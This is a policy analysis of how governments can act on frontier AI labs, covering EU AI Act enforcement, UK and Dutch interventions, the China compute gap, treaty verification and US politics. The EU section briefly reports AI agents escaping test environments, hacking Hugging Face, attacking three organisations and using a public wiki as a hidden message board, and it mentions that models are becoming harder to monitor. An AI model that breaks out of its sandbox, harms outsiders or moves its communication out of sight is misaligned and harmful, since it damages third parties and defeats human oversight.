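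These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed a different part of the act, on high-risk uses of AI such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. That delay does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

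The Commission's AI Office has four main powers:

| Article | What the Commission can do | Important details |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | It can fine a company for a false, incomplete or misleading answer |
| 92 | Evaluate a model | It can demand access, including to source code, and appoint outside experts |
| 93 | Require a company to obey the act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company |
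| 101 | Impose fines | The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only if it has evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern". In its dialogue with the Commission, a company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A company can also challenge a fine in the EU's courts. It therefore has much more protection than Anthropic had against Washington's export letter in June.

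Fines depend on worldwide sales. If Anthropic's revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 only matches the third, it will take in about $50 billion for the year, and a fine based on that could reach $1.5 billion. Losing the European market could cost more, about $10 billion a year at the third-quarter rate if EU customers supplied 15% of Anthropic's sales. If a lab paid the fine rather than withdraw its product, the Commission could presumably fine it again, and few European businesses would build on a product that the EU had ordered off the market.

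### How the EU has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office asked more than 30 developers about safety, security, copyright and transparency. Cornelißen notes that most of the requests went to companies that were not already talking informally to the office.

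The Commission became more forceful after several accidents at American labs. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic's Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

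In October the Commission sent questions to both labs about the incidents. It later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the labs had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the labs' replies. As of 6 December, it had not announced a fine or ordered a lab to withdraw a model.

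A case against the labs could fail because the act exempts research. Legal experts doubted in October that the act covered the incidents, because they happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the labs might still have failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly. The Commission would have a stronger argument if an agent ran on a model the lab was already selling in Europe. If the exemption covers every unreleased model, the EU would have little power over accidents inside a lab, even those that damage European computers.

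The AI Office is also short of staff. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's model evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before enforcement began. The policy group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain and others warned in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They urged the EU to develop its own ways to check claims about computing power and test results.

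### Britain reviews deals but has no law for frontier models

Britain's main legal power over AI companies is to control who buys them. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company in certain sensitive fields, including parts of the AI industry. Ministers can attach conditions to a purchase, block it or reverse it. They can also review sales of assets such as source code and probably model weights.

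Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google bought it in 2014 and the act covers only deals since November 2020. Ministers therefore could not undo Google's purchase, though they could review a future sale of DeepMind. The act also does not let them stop DeepMind from training or releasing a model.

Before it won the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised "binding regulation" of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. That July the new government said it would seek to legislate, but had not published a bill by the end of 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but labs take part voluntarily.

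Britain has used the act to undo a completed deal. In November 2022 ministers ordered Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, to sell at least 86% of a factory in Wales that it had taken over the year before. Nexperia complied and sold the factory to Vishay, an American company, for $177 million. That dispute stayed small, but the Dutch government's intervention at Nexperia itself three years later disrupted car production on several continents.

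### What happened when the Dutch took control of Nexperia

Nexperia makes billions of simple, cheap chips that carmakers and other manufacturers need. Its owner is the Chinese company Wingtech, whose founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was also Nexperia's chief executive. Dutch officials feared that Zhang was moving Nexperia's technology and production to China.

On 30 September 2025 the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, became the first minister to use a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods. It let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions for a year without taking ownership. Within days, at the request of Nexperia's other managers, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator.

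China responded on 4 October by banning exports of Nexperia's Chinese-made products. Nexperia made most of its silicon wafers in Europe but sent about 70% of its chips to China to be cut, packaged and tested. Carmakers began to run short of chips within weeks, and Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico. Nexperia's Dutch managers stopped sending wafers to the Chinese factory, which refused to follow their instructions.

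China began to allow exports again in November, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. The court's measures stayed in place, so Wingtech did not regain control of its company.

The fight has since become more expensive for both sides:

- Wingtech's revenue fell by 94% in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026), and the company may seek compensation under an investment treaty. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, but the figures come from Wingtech's accounts.
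- A Chinese court froze 2.14 billion yuan (more than $300 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related Dutch company, as well as Nexperia's stakes in Chinese subsidiaries, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026).
- Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and others, alleging that they built a rival supply chain in China, as Li (2026), in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, reported.
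- In November 2026 the Amsterdam court told Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling has no legal effect there, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

The court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia are looking for investors. Wingtech says they proposed separating the Chinese business from the rest, but the officials deny planning to divide the company, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

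The Dutch government limited Wingtech's control over the European business, but it could not direct the factories in China, and it set off a chip shortage that it seems not to have prepared for. A European government that took over an AI lab could face similar problems. France could pass a law to replace the directors of Mistral, its leading lab, but it could not make Nvidia sell Mistral more chips.

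### Hosts, customers and suppliers

A government's power over a lab depends on what the lab would lose by defying it.

| The country's position | Examples | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| It hosts the lab | United States, China | Give orders about models, staff and ownership | Researchers and customers may leave |
| It has many customers | European Union | Fine the lab or ban its products | The lab can keep training, and local users lose the product |
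| It makes a vital part | Netherlands, Taiwan | Refuse to supply the part | The effect may be slow, and other countries can retaliate |

Even one medium-sized market can get an AI company to change its product. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. ChatGPT returned four weeks later with clearer privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. OpenAI could make these changes cheaply. A demand to stop developing stronger models would threaten its whole business, and the company would probably leave Italy rather than comply. The EU would be harder to leave because it is a much bigger market, but the US government might retaliate against such a demand, as it has threatened to do over digital services taxes.

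A government can affect every lab at once by restricting a supplier they all depend on. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has used export licences to keep them from China since 2019. If it also blocked sales to the factories that make Nvidia's chips, the labs would run short of them, but only slowly, because existing machines and data centres would keep working. ASML also depends on American parts and could soon have trouble building its machines if the US government withheld them.

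China has a similar power over rare earths, metals used in chipmaking equipment and many other products. It announced broad new export controls on these metals in October 2025, then suspended the controls for a year as part of a deal with Trump. Nexperia's packaging factories gave China leverage more quickly, because carmakers had only a few weeks' supply of the cheap parts packaged there.

### Foreign reactions to the American shutdown

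After the Fable 5 shutdown in June 2026, businesses abroad knew that they could lose an American model overnight. The Cairo Review predicts that governments and companies outside the United States will adopt more Chinese open-weight models. Neither Washington nor Beijing can switch these models off, but Beijing could stop Chinese labs from publishing the next version.

In India, Reddy argued in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the American review system makes it uncertain who will get frontier models. He expects more debate about AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to use AI without another government's permission. Cornelißen advises German project managers to treat the loss of a model in the EU as a separate risk and to rehearse switching to a second supplier or a model they run themselves. He is concerned about action by Brussels as well as Washington,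 because a European recall would have the same effect on a German company.

So far, these are mostly predictions and advice. Anthropic's revenue from July to September was higher than in the first half of the year, so customers did not abandon it in large numbers after the shutdown. But that total includes American customers, so Anthropic could still have lost customers abroad. Companies may also keep buying Claude while they prepare an alternative, in which case Anthropic would lose their business only after another shutdown.

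## Would AI work move abroad if one country taxed or stopped it?

Opponents of taxing or restricting AI labs often warn that the work would go abroad. They may mean that a lab would move, that its researchers would leave, or that foreign labs would overtake it. A modest tax would probably do little to cause any of these, but an American halt that lasted for years could well let Chinese labs take the lead.

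### Would a lab leave?

A lab can move its headquarters without moving its work. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links companies based in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but finds only one position located in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four are located in Vietnam.

Moving only its headquarters would save an American lab little tax. Under a 2004 law, the United States generally still taxes a company as American if it reincorporates abroad and its old shareholders keep at least 80% of it. A levy on sales to American customers would apply no matter where the lab had its headquarters.

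Companies move some work when taxes differ. The economists Xavier Giroud and Joshua Rauh used census records to follow companies with sites in several American states. When a state raised its corporate tax, companies cut jobs and closed sites there, and about half of the effect came from shifting work to other states. Moving to another country is harder than moving to another state, so a national tax should drive away less work.

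A ban can push an industry abroad within months. When China banned bitcoin mining in 2021, its share of the world's mining fell from 46% in April to almost nothing in July, according to researchers at Cambridge University. Miners shipped their machines abroad, and the American share doubled to 35% by August. But by January 2022 about a fifth of the world's mining was back in China, much of it hidden.

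AI training would be harder to move than cryptocurrency mining. A mining machine works alone and needs only a slow internet connection, while a large training run needs tens of thousands of chips with fast links between them, plus cooling and a huge power supply. Few other countries have the capacity for it. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which leaves about 18% for all other countries combined.

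Cheap electricity does little to attract AI work either. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) compared 85 countries and found that the cost of producing AI computing power differs by only 12–20%, because chips make up most of the cost and sell at a world price. Stable rules, reliable power contracts and access to finance matter more. An electricity tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would add less than 1% to the compute bill of the lab in the earlier tax example, giving it little reason to move. Sudden orders like the one that shut down Claude Fable 5 could discourage new data centres more than a predictable tax would.

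A lab could copy its model weights to another country in hours, but the Commerce Department could forbid the transfer with another is-informed letter. Exporting advanced chips to many countries already requires a licence. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres abroad may also attract attacks from hostile states.

### Would the staff leave?

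The best evidence on whether taxes make researchers move abroad comes from patents. The economists Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Stefanie Stantcheva followed inventors who moved between eight rich countries from 1977 onwards. They compared the top 1% of inventors, who usually earn enough to pay the top tax rate, with less successful inventors, whom that rate affects less.

Suppose a country with 500 foreign and 500 home-grown star inventors raises its top tax rate from 40% to 46%. Each inventor would then keep 54 cents of an extra dollar instead of 60, or 10% less. The economists' estimates imply that the country would lose about 50 of the foreigners (10%) but only one or two of its own citizens (0.3%).

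American labs employ many foreigners. In 2022 the think tank MacroPolo found that about 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. But inventors were less sensitive to taxes in a country where their employer did most of its research, as American labs do in the United States. A token tax also would not fall directly on researchers' pay.

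Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson studied star scientists who moved between American states and found that when a state let them keep 1% more of their income, the net flow of scientists into that state eventually rose by about 1.8%. A state such as California could therefore lose more researchers through its own tax than the country would through a federal one.

Other policies may matter more than tax. Congress had not taxed AI, yet AI talent migration to the United States has dropped by 89%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

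The closest precedent for a halt is President Bush's 2001 decision to limit federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells. Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern compared the field with similar areas of biology. They estimated that American output fell 35–40% below what they would have expected without the limits, mostly between 2001 and 2003. It then recovered as scientists at elite universities and those with foreign partners found ways around the restrictions.

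Bush's policy still allowed privately funded research, whereas a legal halt would stop AI researchers from doing their job at all, so more of them would probably leave. Many would presumably move to cities such as London, where the labs already have offices, so a halt that also covered Britain would keep more of them at home.

### How much computing power does China have?

China has plenty of buildings and electricity for AI but lacks advanced chips. Its data centres of all kinds have more than 24 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States and about 14 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). That is over 40% of US capacity, but China has only about a seventh as much AI computing power as the United States.

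Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest for AI. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that it has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They measured the cooling equipment in satellite photographs to estimate roughly how much power the chips can use, and used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were inside.

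Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Horinger has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though the true figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. That range is 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

China may have larger sites. According to James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, the Chinese lab Z.ai was reported in July 2026 to have finished a one-gigawatt data centre with only Chinese chips and switched on part of it. Filling it with chips like Horinger's would give it roughly 40% of Colossus 2's capacity. Horinger mainly uses Ascend 910C chips, and filling the Z.ai site would take about two thirds of all those Huawei had sold by March, so it is probably far from full.

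National totals are uncertain too. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because they include only systems that researchers could verify. Epoch AI notes that Chinese labs can also rent chips in other countries, which American export rules generally allow.

### How far behind are the best Chinese models?

Since 2023, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, and never by less than four months, according to Epoch AI data through December 2025. The Decoder reported that the US government's testing centre rated DeepSeek V4 Pro on par with an American model released eight months earlier.

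The gap looks tiny by other measures. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was around 3%, the lowest on record, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily.

A small gap in scores can still mean a long delay. In December 2025 DeepSeek released a model that scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index, 6% below Google's best model at the time. OpenAI had released a model with about the same score in April, so DeepSeek was more than seven months behind. The delay is more useful than the score gap for judging a halt, because it gives a rough idea of how long the American lead would last.

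The gap also varies by skill. Moonshot, a Chinese lab, claims that its Kimi K3 model is comparable to the best American ones (Council on Foreign Relations, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*). But when the American and British governments tested its hacking ability in July (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026), it scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

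The gap may now be growing. According to the 27 November headline of *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls.

### The case that a halt would hand China the lead

Suppose the United States stopped training stronger models for two years. If Chinese labs were seven months behind and advanced at the frontier's current pace, they would catch up in seven months and be 17 months ahead when the halt ended. If AI speeds up AI research, as the labs expect, American companies might never close that gap.

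The failure of one Chinese lab would not prevent AI work from moving to China. The country has dozens of capable labs, while the United States has three leading ones, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). A US halt could even help Chinese labs get computing power, because American cloud companies with idle chips abroad could legally rent them to Chinese customers.

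A halt in the United States alone might not make anyone safer. If the danger comes from superintelligence itself, a Chinese lab could also build it, and the world would face the same risk a little later. The United States would also have given up its military and economic advantage and most of its bargaining power over the rules for AI.

### How fast could China go alone?

The calculation above assumes that Chinese labs would not slow down without American ones to follow. More generally, if they are L months behind and move at a fraction r of the frontier's present speed, they catch up after

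L / r months

A seven-month gap would take 14 months to close at half speed and 28 months at quarter speed. Only the 28 months would be longer than the two-year halt.

A shortage of chips is the main reason to expect a slower pace. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory. Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because demand in China far exceeds supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

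Despite this shortage, Chinese labs have stayed within months of the frontier. One explanation is that following takes fewer resources than leading. Chinese labs can see which American ideas work, and some have copied American models' abilities through distillation, which SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* examines. If the American labs stopped producing better models, there would be nothing new to copy. But Chinese labs also do original work, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a world ranking for AI agents that write software.

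China's government might also choose to slow AI development. The Communist Party tightly controls chatbots at home and has no obvious reason to want AI it cannot control. In November 2024, Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But that promise required little of China, and its leaders may believe they can control systems that frighten American researchers.

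Better evidence could settle much of this:

| Question | A US halt is riskier if | A US halt is safer if |
|---|---|---|
| Do Chinese labs depend on American models? | The gap stays the same after American labs block distillation | The gap grows by several months |
| Can China get enough chips? | Huawei solves its memory shortage, or Washington allows large exports | Chinese labs keep delaying models for lack of chips |
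| Does Beijing want to slow down? | It speeds up its labs when American ones pause | It holds back a powerful Chinese model for safety reasons, or admits inspectors |

The first question may be the easiest to answer, because American labs are already trying to stop distillation. Researchers would need private tests to measure the gap, since a lab can train its model to do well on public ones.

On present evidence, the United States would probably keep its lead through a halt of up to six months. It might well lose that lead in a two-year halt, unless China joined it or Chinese labs slowed to less than a third of the frontier's present speed.

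### Rules that several countries share

A tax on sales to local customers needs little coordination, except to protect smaller countries from American retaliation.

The United States could begin by agreeing on restrictions with its allies. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) calls for democracies to work together on AI computing power, though to pull ahead of rivals rather than to stop AI development. The same countries could agree on common limits, and a lab that wanted to avoid those limits would then have few places to go.

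Washington can keep China's computing power low while American labs pause only if its chip export controls work. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Legal sales could matter even more. Three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

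ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* recommends "know your customer" checks, which would require sellers to find out who really uses their chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exported chips to report their location. A trusted server could send each chip a coded question and time the reply. Signals travel through fibre-optic cable at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the question being sent, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the server were in Singapore, the chip could be in Malaysia but not in Beijing. A smuggler could disconnect the chip, but the seller would notice that it had stopped replying.

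If China and the United States agreed to stop AI work, each would want proof that the other had stopped. Satellites can find large sites, as the work on Horinger shows, but a low limit on the size of training runs would be hard to check this way. About 800 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in a year, using little more than one megawatt. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take a site the size of Horinger about a year, and a site that large is much harder to hide.

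Inspectors would therefore have to track chips from the factory as well as look for buildings. This is possible for new chips because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading ones, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Tracking China's own chips would require inspectors in Chinese factories. Under the 1987 nuclear treaty between Reagan and Gorbachev, each side similarly kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years.

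The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that wants a halt, published a draft treaty in 2025. The treaty would cap training at 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. The low chip threshold would make cheating harder but would also bring many universities and small companies under inspection.

A treaty could also remove the risk of stopping alone by taking effect only when enough countries had joined. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, could take effect only after at least 11 countries that together used two thirds of those chemicals had joined. An AI treaty would also have to name China as a required member, because China has only about 10% of the world's AI computing power and the other countries could meet even an 80% threshold without it.

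Sanders's superintelligence bill would instead start the American pause immediately and then seek an agreement with China. This might show China that the United States was serious, but it would also give China a reason to delay the talks while its labs caught up. Congress could reduce that incentive by letting the pause expire after six months unless China had accepted inspections.

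## Which political forces stand in the way, and which push for action?

Most of the stronger tools need an act of Congress. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and many of them want to restrict AI. But President Trump can veto their bills until January 2029, and he has called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "HOAX".

### What the industry's election money bought

Most of the AI industry's election money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. They spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tally cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The industry could easily have spent more, since Anthropic alone took in more than that every half day in its third quarter.

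The money came from two rival networks. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network set out to punish lawmakers who push state AI rules. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors.

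The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

The Leading the Future and Public First networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores. As a New York state legislator, Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, which makes large AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. When he ran for Congress, Leading the Future spent money to oppose him, and Public First spent even more to support him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so his defeat did not give Leading the Future an ally.

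Both networks then largely avoided close races. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The largest exception was South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races also lost, but Republicans lost almost everywhere, so these results are weak evidence of the effect of AI money.

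Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The money may still influence politicians in ways election results don't show. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores may decide not to write a bill, and a donor who helps a candidate in a safe seat can expect a meeting later.

Companies also pay lobbyists directly. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and Meta spent more than $26 million.

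### How a 90-day review became a 30-day one

Industry's influence on the White House is clearest in the June 2026 executive order on testing frontier models. An early draft would have given the government 90 days to review each model before release. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes that review as mandatory. Other accounts are less definite, and Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports only that some people pushed to make it mandatory.

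AI companies argued that compulsory testing would slow them down, help Chinese rivals that faced no equivalent rule, and set a precedent for government control over releases. The claim about Chinese rivals was only partly right, because Chinese officials already check chatbots for forbidden content before launch.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony after a call from David Sacks, his former AI adviser. He said the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". On 1 June Trump, Sacks and White House staff discussed a new version, and Trump signed it privately the next day. That morning, some people in the industry had thought the talks were still going on.

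According to Axios, Sacks got the review shortened to 30 days, the process made voluntary, and its scope limited to advanced models. He and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, also pushed for the sentence that rules out mandatory licensing. This account relies on an unnamed source, who may have wanted to give Sacks the credit. Trump had not been keen on the earlier draft either, so he may have needed little persuasion.

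The companies' victory protected them only briefly. The order states only that it does not itself authorise licensing, so the government could still use any other law. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

### An economy that depends on AI spending

Any president who considers a halt has to worry about a recession. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computers, software and similar equipment made up 4% of the American economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. The 92% figure overstates what the country would lose without AI, because companies import much of the equipment and, as Furman noted, without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries.

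Share prices can fall before any law passes. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the midterms, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report. Investors also worried that the industry's huge spending would not pay off.

Economists often estimate that households cut their yearly spending by about three cents for each dollar they lose on shares. If a halt to AI development reduced the value of shares by $5 trillion, spending would fall by about $150 billion a year, or half a per cent of the US economy. Cancelled data centres would add to the damage. A 3% levy on AI sales would do far less harm, so fear of a recession is a much stronger argument against a halt than against a modest tax.

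### The military's reliance on the labs

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed agreements with the Pentagon in July 2025. In February 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Anthropic's model, Claude, in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

The Pentagon can replace a single supplier, as it largely did with Anthropic. But an industry-wide halt would stop all its American suppliers from improving their models, while China could continue. Defence officials would probably demand an exemption for military work, which could badly weaken the halt because the labs could continue training stronger models under defence contracts.

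### Too few experts in government

Government agencies have also lost staff they would need to carry out new AI laws. The Internal Revenue Service, which would collect a token tax, lost about a quarter of its workforce in 2025. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, lost about a third.

The law firm WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how such cuts have weakened CISA's ability to deal with AI-enabled attacks (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). It expects similar questions about the government's AI testing centre, which has changed its name twice and lost some leaders and staff.

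The shortage of experts affects licensing more than it affects taxes or limits on data centres. Auditors can check a levy on sales from invoices, and inspectors can see whether a company is building a data centre. Licensing needs people who can judge whether an unfamiliar model is dangerous, and the labs pay such people many times a federal salary. If Congress required licences without hiring enough experts, officials would either delay every model or approve models based on the labs' own assurances.

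### The fight over state laws

States have passed most of the binding American rules on AI, and the industry's main request to Congress is to override them. In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to Trump's main tax and spending bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Trump cannot cancel state laws by executive order, but that December he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept rules he considered too burdensome.

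In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed a compromise. Their draft combined federal rules with a three-year override of state laws on AI development, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, opposed the override. A group of House Democrats working on AI policy said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, supported overriding state laws but wanted a different committee chairman to write the bill.

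Democrats could still offer the industry an override of state AI laws in return for strict federal testing. The risk for them is that Congress might pass weak rules that replace stronger ones in California and New York. But without an override, companies have less reason to support any federal bill.

### Do worried voters vote differently?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of adults said so, including majorities of both parties, while 8% said it was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac also found that 91% want safety guardrails for AI, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

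These answers do not show how much people would give up for safety. Agreeing with "guardrails" is easy, and support might fall if a pollster mentioned higher prices or a Chinese lead in AI. Voters who fear AI can still choose a candidate based on other issues, such as the price of petrol.

There is good evidence that opposition to data centres changes votes. Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day. Chow (2026) concludes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres also helped Democrats win. But voters' main worries were the economy and the state of democracy, according to the Associated Press's *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep* (2026), so Democrats might have won both chambers without the issue.

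Fear of superintelligence has not had a comparable test. WilmerHale lists job losses, electricity bills and children's safety as the AI concerns that candidates of both parties campaigned on. Someone who votes against a data centre because of her electricity bill may not object if the company builds it in another state.

### Alliances between left and right

Politicians who agree on little else have worked together on AI. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked for a vote on their testing bill in September. They wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want to require a "kill switch" that lets a person shut an AI system down. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist,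 signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence that Sanders's data-centre bill quotes.

These efforts gained urgency in September, when several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their own products could threaten humanity's existence. Some lab employees, including Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, go further and endorse Sanders's ban on superintelligence. Trump responded by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them.

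None of this produced a law before the election. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before its six-week recess. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that senators of both parties disagreed over how far a safety bill should go. Politicians who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about whether officials should test models, license them or ban them.

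### What the midterms changed

Democrats took both the House and the Senate from the Republicans on 3 November. WilmerHale put the results at 256 House seats to 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races undecided. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote on 19 November that his party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats.

Even these majorities are too small to make law without Trump or a large number of Republicans:

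| What Democrats want to do | Votes needed | Republican votes needed if all Democrats agree |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 of 435 | None |
| Pass a tax bill in the Senate under special budget rules | 51 of 100 | None |
| End debate on most other Senate bills | 60 of 100 | 4 or 5 |
| Override a veto | 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate | Up to 34 in the House, 11 or 12 in the Senate |

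Reconciliation, the Senate's special process for budget bills, could help a token tax pass. It would not help a licensing law, because it excludes measures whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. Democrats could also change the Senate's rules to end debate with a simple majority, but Trump could still veto a bill passed that way.

Congress could also attach AI rules to a bill it has to pass every year, such as the one that authorises defence spending. A president who vetoed the bill would also block everything else in it. Trump has said he does not want to spend two years "vetoing everything", so he might accept modest rules in such a bill. But McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from his administration.

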